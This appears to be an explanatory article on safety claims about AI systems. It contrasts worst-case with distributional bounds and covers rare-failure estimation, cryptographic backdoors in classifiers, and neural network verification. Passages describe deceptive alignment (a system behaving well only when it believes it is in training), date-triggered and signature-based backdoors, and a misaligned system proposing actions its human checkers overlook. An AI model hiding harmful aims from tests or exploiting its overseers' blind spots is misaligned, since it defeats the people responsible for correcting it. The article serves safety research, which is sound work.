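# Worst-case and distributional safety claims about AI systems, and how to estimate rare failures

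## What a safety claim about an AI system states, and why rare failures matter

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement that the system will not fail in a particular way, or will do so only very rarely. The failure might be a chatbot giving working instructions for a weapon, or a coding agent deleting a company's records. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and regulators, customers and outside evaluators then have to decide how much to trust the claims.

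A claim that an AI system does not fail in a particular way can mean two things. A *worst-case claim* is that no input in a stated set causes the failure. A *distributional claim* is that the failure has a very small probability when inputs are drawn at random from a stated source. Proof is the natural way to support the first kind of claim, and sampling the second. The difference matters a great deal for failures that are rare and very harmful, but hardly matters for frequent ones, because ordinary testing finds them either way.

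### The notation and the two claims

M is the model, x is an input and M(x) is the model's output on x. The *input distribution* D assigns a probability to each possible input. The *failure predicate* C is a formally specified yes/no test on the output, with C(M(x)) = 1 if the failure occurred and 0 if it did not.

This notation follows *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which Mark Xu wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in September 2024. ARC does mostly theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of building systems that try to do what their operators want. Xu's running example is a powerful engineering assistant that takes a project description x and suggests an action M(x). Its owners want help with many kinds of project, but it must never suggest an action that results in large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. Here C is a test for such harm.

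In symbols, the worst-case claim is

C(M(x)) = 0 for every x in S,

where S is the stated set of inputs, in the simplest case every input that the system accepts. For the assistant this means that no project description, however odd or malicious, leads to a harmful suggestion.

The distributional claim is

Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ] ≤ ε, where x ~ D.

The expression x ~ D means that x is a random draw from D, and ε is the bound on the failure probability. With ε = 10⁻⁹, at most one project description in a billion leads to a harmful suggestion, provided that descriptions arrive in the way D describes. The claim leaves room for failing inputs to exist, and someone who knows one of them can trigger the failure at will. It also has no content until somebody states D: "one in a million" has to be one in a million of something. (There are mixed forms too, for example a probability bound that holds separately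 for every input.)

Xu assumes that the test C has a reasonable chance of catching any real catastrophe, that it is possible to find a useful assistant that never triggers C, and that the owners have the resources to run C during training but not on every output afterwards. Without the last assumption, much of the problem would go away, because the owners could block whatever C flagged. Xu notes that blocking might still be unsafe if the assistant is working in an emergency and there is no harmless fallback action.

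### Where the randomness comes from, and who judges

Chance affects both which input arrives and which output the model gives to it. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

Running a model at temperature 0 removes the randomness from its output, because the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Wu and Hilton (2024) did this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. At this setting, M is a deterministic function, so each input either always causes a failure or never does, and all the probability in the claim comes from D.

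Most deployed chatbots do not run this way, so for each fixed prompt there is some probability that a sampled output shows the failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the *elicitation probability*. They found that many prompts have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, for instance below 0.01. A model that refuses a prompt almost every time can still produce useful instructions for something dangerous if someone asks often enough. When outputs are sampled, the probability in the distributional claim is the average of the elicitation probabilities over prompts from D.

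An average like this can be the same in very different situations. The distributional claim that the overall failure probability is 10⁻⁶ holds if one prompt in a million always fails and the rest never do, and it also holds if every prompt fails once in a million tries. In the first situation, an attacker needs to find the right prompt, and a tester who repeats a wrong one will never see a failure. In the second, an attacker can repeat any prompt until it fails.

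C is an idealized test. In practice, a *judge* has to compute it, and the judge can be a program, a second model or a person. For some of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used a simple program that counted an answer about making a dangerous substance as useful if it contained a certain keyword. Wu and Hilton sketch a more flexible judge for the failure "M writes buggy code". They would ask GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, whether the code contains bugs, and count a failure if the reply ends in YES. This is still a formal definition because it fixes a yes or no for every output.

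By default, Xu would use a weaker but trusted AI system to judge the engineering assistant. To make up for its weakness, the judge would get more time than the assistant, the chance to question the assistant about each part of the assistant's plan, separate experiments to check the answers, and an instruction to flag anything it did not understand. Every judge makes errors, so the measured failure rate is the rate of failures according to the judge.

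### What a small probability amounts to in use

Even a system that rarely fails can fail often if it receives enough queries. Suppose a developer claims that a system's failure probability is at most ε = 10⁻⁶, the true probability equals that bound, and the system receives a million queries a day. The expected number of failures per day is 10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 1. If the queries are independent, the chance of a day without any failure is (1 − 10⁻⁶) raised to the power of a million, which is about 1/e, or 37%. The chance of at least one failure that day is therefore about 63%.

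The same arithmetic for other values of ε, still at a million queries a day:

| ε | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 1% | 97% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 3.6% |

Since ε is an upper bound, these figures are the worst the claim allows, not a forecast. The percentages, unlike the expected number of failures, depend on the queries being independent. If failures cluster, for example because users share a prompt that causes them, the average stays the same, but more days pass without a failure and the remaining days have more failures each.

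A million queries a day is also a modest volume. By mid-2025 users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per message means 2,500 failures a day, or one about every 35 seconds. To expect no more than one failure a year, a developer would need a failure probability of around 10⁻¹² per message.

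Tests are far smaller than this. Jones and colleagues write that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. A system that fails once in a million queries will get through a thousand-query test without a failure 99.9% of the time, but at a million queries a day it will fail about once a day. Wu and Hilton note that if the probability of failure is far below one over the number of samples, the observed rate is nearly always zero, so testers cannot use it to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, 10⁻¹⁰ means a failure every four days and 10⁻²⁰ means one in about a hundred million years.

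Whether a rare failure is alarming depends on how serious it is. Few people would hold back a product because it is rude to one user a day.

### Why good average performance says little about rare failures

Developers train a model by adjusting it to lower its average loss, a numerical penalty for bad outputs, over many examples. A rare failure barely affects this average, even when its penalty is heavy.

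Suppose version A of a model has an average loss of 0.200 and never fails. Version B is slightly better at ordinary work, with a loss of 0.190, but it fails badly on one input in a million, with a loss of 1,000. These failures add 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 0.001 to B's average loss, bringing it to 0.191. B is therefore still better on average, and the ranking would reverse only if the loss per failure exceeded 10,000.

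Failing inputs may not appear in training at all. In 100,000 random examples, an input type with a frequency of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once. If it does not appear, the model's behaviour on it depends on how the model generalises from other examples. Xu adds that a system usually spends more time in deployment than in training. Even if the inputs were of exactly the same kind throughout, the system could therefore fail with a constant probability that is too low to show in training but high enough to make an eventual failure likely. In practice the inputs generally change, which can make a once-rare failure common. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives this as its first motivation.

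The usual remedy is *adversarial training*. A red team (people or programs whose job is to make the system fail) searches for failing inputs, and the developer trains on whatever the team finds. This helps with failures the team can find, but Xu objects that users may try inputs the team never considered, or search harder than it did. As failures become rarer, finding even one can take more searching than is realistic, and a developer whose red team finds nothing can't tell whether the system is safe or the search was too short. Xu proposes treating the red team as a random process for producing inputs, in effect as a D, and estimating the probability that it produces a failure. That probability could be meaningful even if the team never finds one.

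Xu gives another reason to care about tiny probabilities, one that does not depend on query volume. A system might have harmful aims but behave well whenever it believes it is in training, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. However good the system is at recognising training, it will presumably make an occasional mistake and act harmfully during a test. A benign system would almost never take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated. The deceptive system's failure rate could therefore be minute and still far higher than the benign system's, in which case even a rough estimate would distinguish them.

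The argument seems sound, but it needs a judge with no blind spot that the system can exploit and a D that includes the situations in which the system would misbehave. Xu concedes both points. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If D contains no input suggesting that date, a failure probability of zero under D does not show that the model will be safe in 2032.

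### Christiano's argument about irreversible failures

Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, published *Learning with Catastrophes* on 28 May 2016 (Christiano, 2016). He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once, and observed that ordinary machine learning cannot reliably avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions. In February 2018 he argued that an average-case guarantee on the training distribution is not enough, because a powerful system that fails catastrophically may quickly do irreversible damage.

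When no single decision matters much, a developer can watch for errors, retrain on them and tolerate the errors made in the meantime, so good average performance is roughly what one wants. When a failure is irreversible, retraining comes too late. Daniel Ziegler, interviewed on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, 2022), credits Christiano with using this contrast to split the alignment problem in two. One part is that oversight is hard, because people struggle to tell whether a system's action was a good one. The other is handling the high-stakes failures that would remain even with perfect oversight.

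Christiano's 2016 model has most of the components used today. An agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript, and a judge labels transcripts as catastrophic or not. The judge is available in training but not while the agent is acting. Christiano scores an algorithm separately on the probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward if no catastrophe occurs, so that good ordinary work cannot offset a catastrophe as it did for version B.

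Whoever writes a safety claim decides what counts as a catastrophe. Christiano's example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Eight years later, Xu described a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic, and gave the destruction of all life on Earth as an example of a catastrophe.

Christiano also assumed that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post called this a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and the judge evaluates only outcomes, some environment will cause a catastrophe no matter how the agent behaves. Either the claim must limit what the environment can do, or the judge must evaluate the agent's decisions as well as outcomes. Another commenter doubted that the exercise was necessary, arguing that even a fairly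 weak system that accepted human correction would have enough knowledge to avoid catastrophes in practice, but agreed that stronger guarantees would be better.

With unlimited computing power, a simple solution in Christiano's model would be to search every possible environment for a catastrophe before each episode, train on any that turns up, and repeat until none is left. That search is exponentially large, so adversarial training replaces it with one that takes less computation. Christiano thought in 2016 that adversarial training could not work on its own.

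That gap motivated the later work on estimation. If nobody can search everything, it may still be possible to estimate how often failures occur without finding one. Wu and Hilton, whose project Christiano advised, defined this task as *low probability estimation*. ARC's announcement of their paper, titled *Low probability estimation in language models*, describes it as a potential technique for mitigating worst-case behaviour. Christiano has since returned to ARC as executive director to advance the wider research programme, as he explains in *Returning to ARC*.

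The programme is still more a hope than a method. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the plan as estimating the probability of catastrophic failure from the model's internal structure, then training the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The researcher says ARC has spent very little time on realistic input distributions, the D of the claim. He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is deciding which behaviour to reward, which is close to the choice of C.

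## Writing the claim down and choosing its form

Before proving or estimating anything, someone has to decide what counts as a failure, which inputs the claim covers and how often each input occurs. The same system can satisfy a claim under one set of choices and violate it under another.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a very small neural network that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns one number, and counts a negative output as a failure. In the notation above, S is the unit square and C(M(x)) = 1 when M(x) < 0. The input (1, 0) gives −5, so the worst-case claim is false. If inputs are limited to two decimal places, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 of them, and 8,951 fail. Marzari and colleagues call this fraction, 87.7%, the *violation rate*. Their counting method divides the square into regions where every input fails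 and regions where none does. A developer who restricted S to the safe regions would therefore have a true worst-case claim about the same network.

The violation rate is the failure probability when D is uniform over S. Marzari and colleagues suggest reading it as the probability of an unsafe action, which is correct only if inputs arrive uniformly in service. They ran their experiments on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and aircraft do not meet at evenly spread positions and speeds. A system with a violation rate of 0.1% could have many failures in service or none, depending on how often real traffic enters the failing region.

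Choosing S and D is harder for a language model because its input is everything it reads, including the operator's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents it looks up. A claim about single messages does not cover a conversation of ten turns. Taking S to be every string the model accepts avoids this problem but makes the set enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. For D, last month's user logs are a defensible choice, though they include few attackers and no use of features added next month.

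### The order of the quantifiers

Let p(x) be the elicitation probability of prompt x. The main forms of claim differ in who or what picks the prompt.

| Claim | In symbols | What picks the input |
|---|---|---|
| No failure at all | C(M(x)) = 0 for every x in S | An adversary |
| Bounded for every prompt | p(x) ≤ ε for every x in S | An adversary, but chance picks the output |
| Most inputs safe, with all their neighbours | Pr[ some x′ within distance r of x fails ] ≤ ε, where x ~ D | D, then an adversary alters it slightly |
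| Most inputs safe, with most of their neighbours | For most x ~ D, a random x′ near x fails with probability at most ρ | D, then chance alters it slightly |
| Bounded on average | The average of p(x) over x ~ D is at most ε | D |

If no input in S ever fails, the other claims also hold, as long as D and the neighbours stay inside S. A bound that holds for every prompt also holds on average under any D. Conversely, if the average is at most ε under every D, then p(x) ≤ ε for every prompt, because for each prompt, some D puts all its weight on it. At temperature 0, p(x) is always 0 or 1, so a bound below 1 for every prompt is the same as the worst-case claim.

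The claim about neighbours comes from work on image classifiers, where the failure is a wrong label and r limits how far an attacker may change the pixels. It covers an attacker who slightly alters an ordinary input, but not one who writes an input from scratch. For text, "slightly" has no standard meaning. It could mean swapping three words or adding a 20-token suffix, so whoever writes the claim has to specify which changes count.

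Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that adversarial training, which aims for safety against all small changes to an input, can be overly conservative and reduce ordinary performance too much. They propose robustness to most changes instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates this argument and adds that, in theory, learning to resist all changes can require arbitrarily many training examples, whereas learning to resist most of them requires no more than ordinary training does. The weaker claim suits sensor noise or typing errors, but it offers much less against an attacker, who doesn't alter inputs at random.

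Quantifier order also matters when the inputs are fixed and only the outputs are random. "For every prompt, the probability of failure is at most one in a million" does not imply "with probability at least 999,999 in a million, no prompt fails". If a million prompts each fail independently with probability 10⁻⁶, the first statement is true. But if the model answers each prompt once, the chance of at least one failure is again 63%, so the second is false. In ordinary English, "a one-in-a-million chance of failure on any prompt" could mean either.

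### From the average to a single prompt

Testers can usually measure only an average, while an attacker cares about the best single prompt. *Markov's inequality* connects the two. If the average of p(x) over D is μ, then for any threshold t,

Pr[ p(x) ≥ t ] ≤ μ / t, where x ~ D.

If a fraction q of prompts have p(x) ≥ t, those prompts alone contribute at least q × t to the average μ, so q × t cannot exceed μ.

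If the average failure probability is 10⁻⁶ and t = 1/2, at most 2 prompts in a million fail half the time or more. With t = 0.01, at most 1 prompt in 10,000 fails at least 1% of the time. With t = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no fraction of prompts can exceed 1. These bounds can't be tightened without further assumptions. For example, if exactly 2 prompts in a million fail half the time and the rest never fail, the average is exactly 10⁻⁶.

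"Two in a million" refers to draws from D, not to distinct prompts, so one popular prompt could account for all of it. For a specific prompt that D produces with probability D(x), the same reasoning gives p(x) ≤ μ / D(x). If μ is 10⁻⁶, a prompt that makes up a thousandth of all traffic can fail at most one time in a thousand, but a prompt rarer than one in a million can fail every time. Almost any particular paragraph of text is rarer than that, and an attacker's prompt is often one that nobody has typed before. The average therefore gives decent assurance about common prompts but none about a specific prompt this rare.

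### Why "never" is the wrong word for sampled outputs

A language model computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function. The probability of token k is exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token gets some probability. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls such a distribution dense. The probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that this holds even for token strings that the standard way of splitting text into tokens would never produce.

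A model that samples from an untruncated softmax gives every harmful text its vocabulary can spell a positive probability after every prompt. The sentence "this model never outputs instructions for a nerve agent" is therefore false for every such model, however safe the model is. This assumes exact arithmetic, since computers round very small numbers to zero. The probabilities can be tiny. A 300-token text whose tokens each have a probability of one in a thousand has a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰⁰, so nobody will ever see it. For these models, the sensible replacement for "never" is a bound p(x) ≤ ε for every prompt x.

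Many operators truncate the distribution, so the software samples only from the highest-scoring tokens and the rest have probability zero. A strict claim that the system never produces a given output can then be true, though someone still has to prove it. The claim applies only to the model with that sampling rule, so it doesn't cover a customer who downloads the weights and samples without truncation.

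The bound also needs a length limit, because a longer answer has more chances to fail. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines *harmful reachability* as the probability that the evaluator judges a sampled continuation of at most L tokens to be harmful. This is the elicitation probability with an explicit length limit.

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) wrote down a claim of this kind and built a system to satisfy it. Their example is a health-advice chatbot that should not help with tax fraud, whatever the user types. They define a set F of forbidden answers and require that, for every prompt x and every answer y in F, the probability of y given x is below ε. To get the bound, they check each proposed answer against a second model, which is trained only on text about the permitted topic and is not given the prompt, so an attacker's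 wording cannot influence it. They suggest ε ≈ 10⁻⁹ for an operator who handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. That rate is about 315 million requests a year, so the figure is about right if F contains a single answer.

But F normally contains a great many answers, and the certificate bounds each one separately. With 1,000 forbidden answers at 10⁻⁹ each, the total probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶, or about 315 forbidden answers a year. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that bounding the total is intractable, because F grows exponentially with answer length and nobody can describe it precisely. In practice they check a finite sample of forbidden answers. The bound holds for every prompt, but the claim is weak in its quantifier over outputs.

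### A defect that no sample will find

Suppose a model takes a 128-bit input and fails on exactly one of the 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible inputs. Its failure probability under uniform inputs is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A tester who had tried a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding the failure. A distributional claim that the failure probability is at most ε holds for an ε far below anything a regulator would ask for, but the worst-case claim is false, and anyone who knows the failing input can cause the failure every time.

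If the model were an ordinary program, the tester could read the code and find the line that checks for the secret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a malicious trainer can hide even the existence of such a check. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant bits, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

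The first of the two results applies to any model, but assumes that the bank can only send inputs and look at outputs. The trainer adds a check for a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a key can produce and that anyone can verify. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can efficiently find any input on which the tampered model differs from the original.

In the other result, the bank can see everything, including the weights and training data, but the result covers only two simple kinds of model: random networks with one hidden layer, and models trained with a method called random Fourier features. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient procedure can then tell a tampered model from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems (lattice problems, in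 the case of random Fourier features) are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In both cases the triggering inputs must have a vanishingly small probability under D, since otherwise an accuracy test would expose them. Yet every ordinary input has a triggering input close by, so almost no input is safe together with all its neighbours. With the signature backdoor, most inputs can still be safe together with *most* of their neighbours, because a random change almost never produces a valid signature.

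The results also imply that a fast certifying program that never approves a non-robust classifier must reject practically all clean classifiers from the affected training method, as well as the tampered ones. If it approved clean classifiers with any appreciable frequency, its verdicts could be used to tell them from tampered ones, which the theorem rules out.

The theorem concerns a malicious trainer and efficient detectors, so it is narrower than the claim that "backdoors are undetectable". Its version for a fully visible model does not cover language models trained in the usual way. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that do not need detection. The buyer can demand proof that the training was honest, including the source of its random numbers, or add random noise to each input before classifying it. Noise works only if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.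 Further training by the buyer may not help, since the signature backdoor can survive it.

In the newest reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that the threat is narrower when attackers can influence training only through the labels on the training examples. A training procedure that installs a hidden trigger rule from labelled examples has in effect learned the rule, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the rule rose together when the key was of an easy kind, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

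Kaneko's result does not refute the earlier theorem, because the trainer in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem tampers with the randomness or the model itself, not just with labels. Kaneko's result also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko concedes that an attacker can make those hard to get. When the trigger is the single secret 128-bit input, a defender with one such example already knows the trigger and does not need Kaneko's result.

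### What each claim costs to decide

One counterexample refutes a worst-case claim, and checking a proposed counterexample takes a single run of the model (or, with random outputs, enough runs to show that p(x) exceeds ε). Finding one can be very hard. For neural networks the problem is *NP-complete*, as Marzari and colleagues note, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red teams can design inputs to expose worst-case behaviour but may miss important classes of risk, and their results vary with the team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available. A search that finds no failure therefore does not prove the claim.

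Computing the exact failure probability is even harder. When inputs are uniformly distributed, it means counting the inputs that fail. Marzari and colleagues prove that this is *#P-complete*, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle for which even finding one solution is difficult. Their exact method becomes infeasible even for moderately large networks.

The number of runs needed to estimate a failure probability depends on the kind of error one accepts. About 18,000 random runs are enough to estimate any failure probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the model. This is an *additive* error, and it is useless for rare failures because it cannot distinguish 10⁻³ from 10⁻⁹. A *relative* error, say within 10% of the true value, would distinguish them. With naive sampling, that accuracy requires observing about 100 failures,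 which takes about 10¹¹ runs if the failure probability is 10⁻⁹.

No algorithm can remove this difficulty for all networks. A method with a guaranteed relative error would have to return zero exactly when the true probability is zero, so it would also solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any failing input exists. Methods for estimating tiny probabilities therefore have to exploit some special property of the model or the inputs, or do without a guarantee.

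Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the harm rate below which ordinary testing stops being informative. Above that rate, a benchmark of modest size can support a claim of safety, and a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. Below it, no feasible benchmark is large enough. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a harm ten times rarer needs ten times as many. Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with this threshold and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones. A clean result can outweigh a failure only when the claim is about a rate, because a single failure refutes a worst-case claim.

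### Guarantees about effects on the world

So far C has been a test on the model's output. People usually care about the effects of that output, such as whether anyone gets hurt. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the claim to those effects, using three components: a *world model* that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof for all inputs or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, so the proposal covers both worst-case and distributional claims. Where neither is available, the proposal accepts an estimate that converges to such a bound as computation grows.

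They argue largely from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A million test miles give some assurance about a self-driving car's next million, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The speaker in the talk *Provably Safe AI* would go further and ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans selling drugs without them.

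Critics reply that this only moves the difficulty. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library argues that even a small language model is far too large for current verification tools. Even if the tools could handle one, he says, someone would still have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong.

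*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the same objection with examples. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but only against errors in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so the proof did not address the other 80%. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people is much further from being possible. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

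These are good objections to a proof that no human will come to harm, but they are weaker against narrower claims. One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* complained that it criticises the modelling of whole human bodies, when the actual proposals include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. The article also describes advocates as promising failure rates of zero, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow a probability bound. Another commenter, an advocate of provable safety, accepted most of the specific points but expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics within a decade, which would make proofs easier to produce.

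The best-known programme of this kind, Safeguarded AI, has since moved towards the narrower claims. Dalrymple directed it at ARIA, a British public research funder. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems and build a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance, with a formally verified firewall as the likely first demonstration. His stated reason was that general AI systems were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway, not that the critics were right. Still, the critics' main objection has the least force for a firewall, because most of what matters about a firewall is software, which a proof can describe exactly.

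### Reasons for assuming the worst

Researchers also use worst-case assumptions as a working method, for several reasons that are easy to confuse. One reason is that something is optimising against them. If a misaligned system proposes actions and ten people check them, the system will presumably propose whatever they overlook. Even if only a tiny share of possible actions would be disastrous, that is no reassurance, because the system is not choosing at random.

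A different reason is that most of the available options are bad, even though nobody is selecting for bad ones. Some researchers argue that most of the systems a training process could produce would be misaligned. This is a distributional claim with a pessimistic estimate of the probability of misalignment. If half of the possible systems were safe, a developer would get a safe one half the time.

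Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is usually untrue, because a method that works under that assumption also works in every milder case. A cryptographer can therefore agree that the scenario is far-fetched and still defend the method, but someone who argues that most trainable systems are misaligned has to show that the bad cases are common.

Worst-case assumptions often make a machine-learning problem impossible to solve. No learning algorithm predicts well on data that an opponent may choose without restriction. In practice, researchers assume the worst about one part of the problem and something milder about the rest, for example that the inputs are arbitrary but the judge is reliable. They can do the same in a safety claim, provided they state which part they assume the worst about and what they assume about the rest.

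### Matching the claim to the harm

A bound on the average is usually enough if users are not trying to cause a failure and the developer can repair the damage, as Christiano's contrast between repairable and irreversible failures suggests. For example, a developer can measure how often a support chatbot misquotes the refund policy with little effort by sampling its answers.

If the harm is irreversible but nobody is trying to cause it, as when a coding agent deletes records that have no backup, the average over D is still the right quantity. But ε has to be small compared with one over the total number of times people will use the system, and D has to include unusual situations. Naive sampling is impractical for probabilities this low, so low probability estimation would be most useful here.

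A bound on the average failure rate over D offers little protection against an adversary, because the attacker's prompts are not drawn from D. A bound that holds for every prompt offers much more. An attacker with n attempts succeeds with probability at most n × ε, even if each attempt builds on the last, because every new prompt is subject to the same bound. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 attempts, that is at most 1%. Limiting the number of queries therefore lowers the bound on the attacker's chance of success. A buyer who does not trust whoever trained the model also faces an adversary, even if the users are honest.

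If the harm from a successful attack can be repaired, as when a filter bypass yields rude text, a modest ε and a red team that keeps finding and fixing holes are often enough. If the harm is irreversible, the developer needs the worst-case claim or a very small ε for every prompt, and nobody can currently prove either for a large language model across a broad class of harms. The practical alternative is to make a claim about a smaller part of the system. For example, an agent whose account has no permission to delete files cannot delete them whatever the model outputs, and that claim concerns a few thousand lines of access-control code, which people know how to verify.

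## Proving a claim for every input in a set

Running a model on examples can prove a worst-case claim only if the input set S is small enough to test every input. *Formal verification* works on whole sets of inputs at once. A program called a verifier computes bounds on the network's possible outputs for inputs in S. If no output within those bounds counts as a failure, the claim holds. If the bounds are too loose to tell, the verifier splits the problem into cases and computes bounds for each.

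### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks in this field are built from *ReLU* units. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and a unit is *active* when its z is positive. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose that any output above 3 is a failure. The worst-case claim is then that y ≤ 3 for every point in the square.

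The simplest method, *interval bounds*, tracks the lowest and highest values each quantity could take. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same bounds hold for h₂, so y lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 3, the method neither proves nor disproves the claim, which is true because the real maximum is 2.

The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, while h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1. Intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x₂. Splitting by which units are active fixes this:

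| Active units | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Only h₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Only h₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Every input falls into one of these cases and y never exceeds 2 in any of them, which proves y ≤ 3.

Within each case the network is a linear function, which is easy to maximise. But the number of cases can double with every unit, so a network with 300 units could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this growth as a major challenge for the field. Verifiers avoid most of these splits. A unit that is active for all of S, or for none of it, needs no split, and good bounds settle many cases before they are split further.

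A verifier can also split the input set. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, then x₁ − x₂ is at most 1, so h₂ ≤ 1 and y ≤ 3. The same argument bounds h₁ on the other half of the square, so one split is enough to prove the claim using only intervals. Splitting works well for five inputs but poorly for an image with thousands of pixel values.

A better bound can make splitting unnecessary. When z is between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line z/2 + 1. Applying that line to both units gives

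y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel here, which they could not do with intervals. This proves y ≤ 3 without a split, though proving y ≤ 2.5 would still require one. The strongest current verifiers combine linear bounds like these with splitting, in a method called *branch and bound*.

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, and *complete* if it settles every claim given enough time. Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this kind can make silly mistakes because their bounds are so loose, but that they work well in practice.

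### What verifiers can prove now

The best-known early result concerns ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system from the previous section. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that splits a ReLU unit into cases only when necessary. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. The ACAS Xu prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 units, five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, and five outputs that determine which turn to advise. Verifying one property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

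The ACAS Xu verification problems are now easy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers settled all 186 of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

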